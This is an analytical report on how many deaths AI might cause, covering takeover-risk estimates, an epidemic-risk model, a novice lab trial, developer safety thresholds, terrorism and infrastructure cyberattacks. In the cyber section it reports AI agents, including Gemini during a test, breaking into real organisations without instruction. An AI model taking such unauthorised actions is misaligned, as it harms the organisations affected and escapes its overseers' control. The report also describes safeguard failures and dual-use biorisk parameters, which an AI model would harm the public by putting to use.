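Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was supporting Coxon's warning. His figure is the only one in the table that refers directly to deaths. The Irish Times shortened his ten years to the time left before the 2030 World Cup and attributed the forecast to a whistleblower, though Hubinger had not left Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Fortune (2026) gives Hinton's own estimate of the chance of extinction as 10% to 20% within three decades.

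In September, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and called these figures personal judgements, according to Infobae, citing Gizmodo. A constant risk of 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so his 15% implies that he expected the danger to grow. By November he had raised his estimate for the next year to about 10%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Part of the rise may reflect his view of AI that speeds up AI research. Over the same two months, his estimate of the chance that progress would keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two-thirds, though he said the data were weak. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports his reasoning that once AI research is fully automated, six months could bring more progress in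 algorithms than the past decade.

The 1 in 3 estimate in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is about what AI might be able to do. A system powerful enough to overthrow a government might never try, so the estimate is compatible with a lower probability of takeover.

In his first lecture Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his September statement that most people "could die" if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence. He also told his audience in Toronto that an AI accident, a term he uses to include a takeover, was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so if he meant it literally, the remark implies that their lifetime chance of dying in an AI accident is at least about a quarter.

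A one-year figure of 20% also circulated in November. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI*, a Bulgarian news report, says Christiano gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent his listeners from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of the collateral damage. This covers more than a takeover, so one person could consistently believe both the 20% and the 10%. But Christiano opened his first lecture by saying that it was very hard to put a number on a takeover. Another speaker may have made the remark, since the Hinton Lectures, where Christiano was speaking, also included panel discussions. The New York Sun's *Superintelligent AI Could Seize Control of Governments, Leading AI Safety Researcher Says* reports a similar one-year warning, apparently from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research. Without a recording that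 shows who said it, it is safest to credit neither man with the 20%.

Sceptics give numbers less often. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report that draws on Business Insider. But he thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks and the danger from biological weapons. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

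Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host, told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that the chance of doom was "literally zero", because competition and the need to pay for every data centre would stop any one AI from taking control of the future. Yet he gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body and moved to silicon, which others might well call extinction.

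Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the nine forecasters of 2023, but she takes the wide spread of predictions as a sign that "we are clueless". Different events and deadlines explain some of the spread, but not the gap between Hubinger's 10% for extinction within a decade and the superforecasters' 0.03% by 2050, since the superforecasters allowed more time and used a slightly broader definition. His figure is over 300 times theirs, and would still be over 80 times theirs if they quadrupled their estimate to allow for recent progress. Hinton himself says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Newspapers also report a skewed sample of these guesses, because a researcher who thinks the risk is one in a thousand has little reason to announce it and is unlikely to make a headline.

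## How many could die if small groups use AI to cause an epidemic?

An epidemic started deliberately by a small group could kill millions of people. Nobody has ever caused one, and forecasters who have studied the question mostly put the annual chance well below 1% unless AI makes it easier. The most detailed public attempt to turn those judgements into a death toll is a model that Righetti published in 2025 for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. His central estimate is 2,000 expected deaths a year without advanced AI help and 14,000 with it, but his ranges include figures more than ten times higher or lower.

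Unlike other biological weapons, infectious diseases keep spreading after an attack. Terrorists' biological attacks killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a count he cites. Without spread, it would take more than ten attacks a year, each killing more than 100 people, to cause even 1,000 deaths a year. He therefore models only epidemics, which he defines as outbreaks that kill at least 10,000 people.

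He also models only attackers who work alone or in very small groups. Governments and well-funded organisations can already do more, so AI may add less to their abilities, but his figures exclude any danger from them.

### From a population to a death toll

Righetti starts with the number of people in the world who have enough money to equip a laboratory, grouped by education. About 150,000 have doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million have bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million have neither degree. He then estimates what share of each group could make a known virus if they had a working laboratory and nobody interfered.

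The experts he interviewed disagreed sharply about that share. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside her own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources and courses. He estimates 20% for people with doctorates (90% interval: 5% to 50%) and 1% for graduates (0.1% to 4%).

These shares account for people who give up. Of the would-be attackers who put in a month of work, he expects 16% to continue for six months and 8% for a year. The survey answers he uses imply that most successful graduates would be among the few who persist for at least a year. Most novices would stop within a few months, so an AI system would have to speed up learning a great deal to make much difference.

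Someone who can make a virus in a good laboratory may still fail outside one, for example because a supplier refuses an order or the police notice. In one database, terrorists succeeded in 263 of 581 attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but individuals succeeded in only 21 of 82. He puts the chance of getting past such obstacles at about two-thirds for people with doctorates and a quarter for everyone else. He set the second figure above his estimate for novices in general, because a novice who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable or persistent.

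Very few people want to cause an epidemic. He estimates that each year 0.3 in every million people with biology doctorates would make a serious attempt, and that the rate among graduates is a tenth of that. He based these figures on comparisons with known attempts at biological attacks and with other rare violence, such as plots to kill American presidents. The public record may be badly incomplete. Some specialists told him that the number of people in the United States who intend to use one particular poison each year is more than 30 times the number of public incidents. One attack may also inspire others, so past averages may not hold.

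He estimates a 20% chance, with an interval of 10% to 40%, that a virus would kill at least 10,000 people if a capable attacker released it. This depends partly on whether scientists already know of a virus that would spread widely, and the experts he surveyed split into two camps on that question.

He estimates the last parameter, deaths in an epidemic that does spread, from records of natural epidemics. His average is 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Because the distribution has a heavy tail, his average depends mainly on how he treats the very largest epidemics. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill over 100 million lowers this to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

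The table gives his estimates for each group. Where AI help would change an estimate, the figure after the arrow includes its effect.

| Parameter | Biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would then get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
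| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

### What AI help would add

The figures after the arrows are for AI that has reached two capability levels. At the first, a randomised trial would show that AI helps an extra 10% of graduates make a virus within three months. At the second, AI would help graduates write attack plans that a panel of government-appointed judges rated satisfactory. Righetti also considers a third level, at which AI or another technology helps discover new viruses that could cause an outbreak like COVID-19.

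| Result, with 90% interval | Without advanced AI help | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI also helps with virus discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | About 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 1.3% (0.17% to 15%) |
| Average deaths in one epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |
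| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | About 50,000 (3,000 to 984,000) |

AI help would multiply the number of capable people by 11 but the chance of an epidemic by only seven, because most of the newly capable people would be graduates or others without doctorates, who he thinks are much less likely to attempt an attack.

He doubles the rate of attempts in those two groups because he assumes more people will try something if they expect it to work. In the model, skill and intent each increase the other's effect. If AI raised graduates' laboratory success to 10% but didn't change how often they tried, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year but their skill stayed the same, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000. Laboratory trials can measure AI's effect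 on skill, but nobody has a comparable way to measure its effect on intent.

Multiplying the entries in the two tables does not give the reported results, mainly because the tables mix medians and means. Righetti gave each parameter a range, and most of the ranges were skewed towards high numbers. He then ran 100,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges, and reported the median result. The figure of 2.5 million deaths, however, is a mean, which is well above the median because the distribution has such a heavy tail.

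His summary tables also mislabel the 67% and 26% as the shares of people who would be caught or stopped, but his working shows that they are the shares who would succeed. One version of the table gives 33% instead of 26%.

Multiplying the 0.15% chance of an epidemic by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice his reported figure of 2,000. A log-normal curve with his range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths has a median of 1 million, and using that median instead gives 1,500 a year, which is closer to his figure.

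Expected deaths are a mean, so his headline medians understate them. If the simulated results are log-normal, his intervals imply a mean of about 8,000 deaths a year without advanced AI help and nearly 60,000 with help in the laboratory and with planning. Decisions about spending on prevention should be based on these means, although the means depend even more than the medians on the least certain part of the model.

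Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year without advanced AI help and 0.6% with AI help in the laboratory and with planning. Their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year (interval 100 to 68,000) to 8,000 a year (interval 550 to 250,000).

The six experts' median estimate with virus discovery, however, was 68,000 deaths a year, which is higher than his. Their medians are also inconsistent with each other, which can happen when medians are taken separately for each question. With AI help in the laboratory and with planning, the experts' chance of an epidemic tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. All the reviewers read a draft of his reasoning before answering, so their broad agreement with him is only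 weak evidence that he is right. They also disagreed with each other on some parameters, where two reviewers' 90% intervals did not overlap.

### What a larger survey found about safeguards

A larger group made forecasts without seeing his estimates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also considered how that chance would change if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached certain levels of ability.

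The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The experts' 0.3% is twice Righetti's baseline, even though the death toll in their question is ten times higher. One likely reason is that their question covered every human-caused epidemic, while he counts only those started by lone attackers or very small groups.

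If the annual probability of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, expected deaths rise by at least 1,200 a year. If such epidemics killed 2.5 million people on average, which is his figure, the increase would be 30,000 a year. The survey and the model are not fully independent, because he used some of the survey's answers to set the model's parameters.

The experts thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. With two sets of safeguards, their estimate fell to 0.4%, which removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. First, AI companies would prevent others from downloading their most advanced models and would protect those models against users who try to bypass their restrictions. Second, the major economies would require companies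 that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

The experts' forecast assumes that these policies exist and work, but nobody has measured their effect on epidemics. The forecast also depends on the most capable models staying closed. If a developer publishes a model that can give the same help, users can run copies outside the developer's control, and DNA screening has to prevent more attacks by itself.

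Some of the abilities in the survey arrived much sooner than the forecasters expected. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them when the researchers ran the test in April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also reached the survey's threshold for long written questions about biological threats.

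Taken literally, the survey now implies a risk of 1.5% in 2028. But experts who expected no AI to pass a test until after 2030 may have assumed that any AI able to pass it would also be far better at everything else. They also gave a higher risk for an AI that passes a test on a computer than for one that enables half of non-experts to make a virus. The second ability is plainly more dangerous, so a difference of a quarter of a percentage point between two of these medians probably means little. Researchers have directly tested whether a high test score translates into help in the laboratory.

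### What novices managed in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and the researchers randomly assigned 77 to also use the leading AI models and 76 to work without AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the judges did not know which group each sample came from. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors.

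Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). In a preliminary survey, experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% would complete them with AI and 12% without it.

AI was of some use. On one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed in a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.3 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

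Putting the second estimate into Righetti's model raises the estimated risk only slightly. People without biology doctorates account for about 30% of the baseline chance of an attack. If AI made them 1.3 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 0.16%. At the top of the interval it would be about 0.21%, still far below the 1% he estimates for AI that reaches his first two levels.

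The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. When the two groups are compared directly, without the statistical model, the top of the 95% interval is a rise from 6.6% to about 17%. That is just over the 10 percentage points that define the first capability level in the GovAI model, so the trial makes an effect that large unlikely but does not rule it out.

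Other features of the trial affect how far its results apply to a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process, so a real attacker would face a harder task. But an attacker could also study at home, which the trial's rules forbade, and work for longer than eight weeks. Some participants with access to the AI hardly used it, and 40% of those with access never gave it a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

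The most serious limitation is that most of the participants' work used models from before August 2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. Even so, the participants had access to o3, which had matched the best virologists on a test, and it did not noticeably help novices to finish the work. That is a good reason to doubt that passing the test multiplies the risk of an epidemic by five.

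Novices gain much more from AI when the task stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, though it made no clear difference on one test, which asked for long written answers about virology. But an attacker needs more than knowledge, and the laboratory trial suggests that much of this gain disappears in hands-on work.

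### Are skill and intent still the bottleneck?

Critics had argued before the trial that information was not the main obstacle. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that current AI models posed no immediate biological risk. Two of the studies it examined, with 45 and 100 participants, compared people planning an attack with AI to people who had only the internet, and neither found that AI gave a statistically significant advantage. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Some estimates it cites put the number of people with the necessary skills and access at 30,000 worldwide, about a third of Righetti's 89,000.

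Peppin and colleagues were right that a good written plan is far from enough to cause an epidemic, and the laboratory trial supports this. The planning studies were weaker evidence because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that future models might do more. They mainly recommended studying the whole chain of steps from intention to release, and the GovAI model is an attempt to do this.

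AI can make an epidemic more likely even if it doesn't make the physical work any easier. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of acquiring the necessary knowledge and then a 1% chance of succeeding at the physical work. The overall chance is 0.2%. If AI raises the first figure to 80% and leaves the second at 1%, the overall chance rises to 0.8%. That is still small, but it is four times as high, and when a single success could kill millions, the increase can add many expected deaths. To show that AI adds little risk, critics need evidence that it doesn't make attackers more likely to complete the whole process, or that the chance of success is so low that multiplying it hardly matters.

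The estimate for each step also has to cover every route through it, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine the routes' probabilities. If an attacker has two independent ways past an obstacle, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance of getting past it is 19%. Counting only one would nearly halve the estimate.

The argument that few people would want to cause an epidemic is harder to test. Most terrorists want attention or political results, and an epidemic would also kill people on their own side. Bombs and guns are also much easier to use. Righetti accepts this, and his baseline implies that someone able to carry out an attack would try only about once a century, with an interval from roughly once in 1,000 years to once in 12. But he argues that a few ideologies, such as those of doomsday cults, favour killing indiscriminately,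 and that some people may have rejected biological weapons because they were too difficult. If so, AI that made the work easier would make more people both able and willing to attempt an attack. The public record contains too few cases to show how many such people there are, though security agencies may have private evidence.

### Which thresholds have developers crossed?

Although this argument continues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined a level of biological capability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared these definitions and what each company had concluded about its models up to April 2026.

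| Company | Lower threshold | Conclusion | Higher threshold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Provisionally crossed by Claude Opus 4 in May 2025; same status for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Significantly helps expert teams to cause far more damage than COVID-19 | Not crossed by Opus 4.7 |
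| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | No definitive evidence for GPT-5, but treated as crossed; GPT-5.5 also treated as crossed | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help | Tests of GPT-5.5 presented as ruling it out |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 | None published | None |

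Anthropic and OpenAI describe their decisions on the lower threshold as precautions. Participants in the laboratory trial could use two of the models that the companies were treating as dangerous, Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 from August 2025. The lack of a clear effect in the trial doesn't show that the companies were wrong to be cautious. They made their decisions months before the results came out, and unnecessary safeguards do little harm compared with a one-percentage-point rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills millions.

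None of the definitions gives a probability, but Righetti's model offers one way to supply the missing numbers. He attributes 12,000 extra deaths a year to AI help with laboratory work and planning. That is a loss of about $100 billion a year at the value American disaster officials place on a life. He argues that this would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" and would justify specific safeguards without blocking AI's uses in medicine.

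Even the companies that wrote the thresholds have trouble with their wording. In its safety report for Opus 4.7, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether any model passes the lower threshold. It added that, on a very literal reading of the higher one, many models already give experts significant help towards new weapons. Anthropic rejects that reading because it poorly matches the danger the company has in mind, and says it will probably revise the text.

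Anterola and colleagues tried to replace this kind of language with a common limit based on expected harm. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biology too limited to support a number. Most tests measure what an AI model knows, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much it helps with the later, physical stages of an attack.

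## How many could die in chemical, conventional or cyber attacks?

Guns, bombs, poisons and cyberattacks usually could not kill as many people as an epidemic because the harm does not spread from person to person. If 100 people catch a disease and everyone infected passes it to two others, the tenth round of infection reaches about 100,000 people without further effort from the attacker. A poison gas kills only people who breathe it, so an attacker who wants twice as many deaths needs about twice as much gas or a place twice as crowded.

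There are two partial exceptions. An attack on a site that already stores dangerous material could release far more than a small group could make. Malicious software can copy itself from one computer to another, but the number of deaths still depends on how many people rely on the systems that fail, and for how long.

### The tolls of past attacks

In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with its own scientists and plenty of money, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point counts 13 deaths, while Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives 19 in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026). Conventional attacks have often killed more people.

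| Attack | Means | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2013 | Bombs | 5 |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Nerve agent | 13 |
| San Bernardino, 2015 | Guns | 14 |
| Paris, 2015 | Guns and bombs | 130 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Truck bomb | 168 |
| United States, 11 September 2001 | Hijacked aircraft | Nearly 3,000 |

If AI had made the Tokyo attack ten times as deadly, the attack would have killed 130 people, as many as the Paris attackers did. That is above California's threshold of 50 deaths but far below the 10,000 deaths in the smallest epidemic in Righetti's model.

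Future attacks could kill more people than past ones, however. Terrorists' chemical weapons have so far been crude, and a group with competent help could make deadlier ones. The hijackers of 11 September combined hijacking with suicide attack, both established methods, and killed far more people than earlier uses of either would have suggested.

### Are ordinary weapons the likelier danger?

Brobst thinks AI companies concentrate too much on weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, and he expects the most likely deadly use of AI to be making such attacks more effective. He notes that the Oklahoma City attack killed 34 times as many people as the Boston attack, and the Paris attack killed nine times as many as the one in San Bernardino. He attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can help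 with.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because the Oklahoma City bombers had military training and the Paris attackers had the Islamic State's support. A chatbot might have given the Boston bombers better instructions, but it could not have replaced the support of an organisation.

There is better evidence that armed groups want this kind of help. Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgent group, for *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. They said the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier and learn from failed attacks. One former commander told her that trial and error can kill, whereas "AI gives you accuracy". These are the fighters' own accounts, and they don't show how many more people died as a result. Juelich acknowledges that none of these uses has yet led to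 the kind of mass-casualty attack that AI safety experts fear.

She also reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government, got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Their report, published on 18 November 2026, is good evidence that the models' safeguards can fail, but a viable plan is only one stage of an attack.

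Brobst may be right about which danger is more likely, even if epidemics account for more expected deaths. Suppose terrorists kill 8,000 people a year with ordinary weapons and AI makes their attacks 25% deadlier. That adds 2,000 deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 expected deaths a year that Righetti attributes to AI help with epidemics. Ordinary attacks would have to become 150% deadlier to match his figure. But the 2,000 deaths would recur almost every year, while his model produces no epidemic in about 99 years out of 100.

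### Cumulative or revolutionary?

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to strengthen existing trends in terrorism, and call the likely result "cumulative rather than revolutionary" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Groups prefer these weapons because they work, while failed experiments with new ones waste money and may expose members to the police.

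AI also can't supply much of what an attack requires. Untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and a complex operation needs money and people who trust each other. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. Like Righetti, they worry more about cults and others who may want mass death for its own sake.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (May 2026) likewise finds limited evidence that AI significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out operations. The CSIS brief quotes this article on speculative worst cases, so the two assessments are not fully independent. Broekaret and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, are also sceptical of the more dramatic claims, but point out that tools that make planning easier are especially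 useful to followers of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State because both groups are now so decentralised.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by contrast, argues that AI lowers the barriers to large attacks that only states could once carry out, including biological attacks and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Its example is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which it says could have done far more damage with AI's help. But Aum already had scientists, so the example supports this view only if the cult lacked knowledge that AI could have supplied. If its main trouble was turning knowledge into a working weapon, information from AI would have helped less.

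AI could cause many deaths even without making individual attacks deadlier. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a simple staged model in which AI help with planning raises the number of attempts and the share that succeed, while practical obstacles still limit the harm from each success. If AI raised both the number of attempts and the success rate by half, and deaths per successful attack stayed the same, total deaths would rise by 125%.

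Armed groups can also change their methods quickly once a new one works. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, according to the same analysis. This rise suggests that terrorists' preference for familiar weapons may not last, though it is not evidence that AI helps attackers, because the cartels learned from people.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

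In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out which decisions led to it. Stephen Casper and colleagues use this method in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, to examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. An attack counts as "major" if it meets the threshold in California's law. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. The predictions concern the same three kinds of attack, so they don't address the bombs and guns that worry Brobst.

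Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the model involved would probably be either a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model, which users can reach only through its developer, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change.

For closed models, he recommends that developers remove hazardous biological research from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its conversations and actions, and restrict users who keep asking about biological hazards. He thinks these layers together make a model very secure, but not perfectly secure. Open models have fewer reliable safeguards. He thinks governments should try to make catastrophic incidents rarer and easier to endure.

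A test by Tech Against Terrorism partly supports him. The organisation put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026). Open and closed models scored about the same, so being closed does not by itself make a model safe. Every model altered to remove its safeguards failed. However, the test measured only whether a model gave an answer, not whether a person could have acted on it. Brian Fishman, in War on the Rocks (2026), adds that freely available models are highly effective but generally receive less scrutiny than those of the large companies.

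Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". Open models have tended to trail the best closed ones by about six months, so in October he thought an open model might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. Events can prove that forecast wrong, unlike his broader claim that "something's eventually going to happen", which has no deadline. He gives no probability for an attack in any particular year.

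### How an outage becomes deadly

A cyberattack on infrastructure kills indirectly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a three-step scenario in which a small group uses AI to attack an essential system, the system goes offline or suffers lasting damage, and people who depended on it die. State hackers completed the first two steps without AI in December 2015, when they cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours.

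When a hospital loses its computers, staff may not be able to see test results or records, and ambulances may have to travel further. A power cut stops medical equipment in people's homes and, if it lasts, hospitals' backup generators run out of fuel. Water pumps and treatment works also need electricity, so a long blackout can leave people without clean water. In winter most heating fails too, and some people poison themselves with carbon monoxide while trying to keep warm.

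Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota studied American hospitals hit by ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. About 3 in 100 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, normally die during a hospital stay. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died. The researchers estimated that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. If one attack disrupted hospitals with 100,000 such patients at once, one extra death per 100 would mean 1,000 extra deaths. The true figure could be higher, because nearby hospitals could no longer take each other's patients.

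Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell found that deaths in New York City rose by 28% during the August 2003 blackout, which meant about 90 extra deaths. Roughly 25 in every million Americans die on an ordinary day, so a 28% rise is about seven extra deaths per million people per day. At that rate, a blackout in a city of a million people would have to last about a week to kill 50. The Ukrainian outage would have caused about one death, too few to notice in the statistics.

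Some figures are much larger. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, described to Shapira a possible AI incident in which 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. He had a rogue AI in mind, but the same calculation applies if terrorists cause the blackout. About 70,000 of those 93 million people would die in a normal month.

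Puerto Rico is a harsher comparison than New York. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths there from September 2017, when Hurricane Maria hit, through February 2018. That is about 0.09% of the island's 3.3 million people, many of whom had no electricity for months.

| Assumed effect on 93 million people | Extra deaths |
|---|---|
| Deaths rise by 28% for a month, as in New York | About 20,000 |
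| 0.09% of people die, as in Puerto Rico | About 84,000 |
| 2.2% of people die, as Harris's figures imply | 2 million |

Harris's toll is 24 times what the Puerto Rican rate would give, even though that rate includes deaths over nearly six months and harm from the storm itself. But neither precedent is a safe upper limit. Puerto Rico received outside help, which would be much scarcer if more than a quarter of Americans lost power at once. Deaths could also accelerate once fuel, clean water and food ran out. Two million deaths would require such a breakdown, so anyone using the figure needs to explain why emergency supplies would fail for so many people.

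### What the cyber evidence of 2026 shows

In February 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* warned of an AI cyberattack that could shut hospitals and black out cities. Over the following months, the attack itself became more plausible. Casper considers models like Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol superhuman at persistent attacks and at finding software weaknesses, and he thinks large attacks on important infrastructure might not require much more powerful models. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recounts that AI agents also broke into real organisations without instruction, including three that Google's Gemini entered during a test.

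The harm in those three cases was unauthorised access. To kill many people, an attacker would also have to reach the equipment that runs an essential service, disable enough of it and keep engineers from restoring it. The break-ins provide little evidence about these later steps, and they aren't reassuring, because Gemini stopped once it was inside and a terrorist would try to go further. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that small groups may be more willing than governments to attack infrastructure because they fear retaliation less.

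Casper expects a temporary shock to cybersecurity. Deaths during that period would depend heavily on how quickly engineers could restore service. At New York's rate, a blackout affecting ten million people would cause about 18 extra deaths if it lasted six hours and about 2,100 if it lasted a month.

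## Could AI make genocide and mass killing by states easier?

Governments have killed far more civilians than any terrorist group has. Nazi Germany and its allies murdered about six million Jews, most of them between 1941 and 1944, without electronic computers. AI is therefore not necessary for genocide, the organised attempt to destroy an ethnic, national, racial or religious group, or for mass killing more broadly, which includes the killing of political opponents and social classes. But it could make such campaigns more likely to begin, faster or harder to escape.

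### What past mass killings required

A state that sets out to kill a large group has to find the group's members and recruit enough people to take part. It also has to hide the killing or feel sure that nobody will punish it, and it needs time to act before someone stops it.

| Case | Deaths | People who took part | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust | About 6 million Jews | Hundreds of thousands | About four years |
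| Treblinka killing centre (part of the Holocaust) | About 925,000 Jews | 115 to 185 staff and guards | 14 months |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 1.2 to 2.8 million | No agreed figure | Nearly four years |
| Rwanda | At least 500,000 | About 175,000 to 235,000 | About 100 days |

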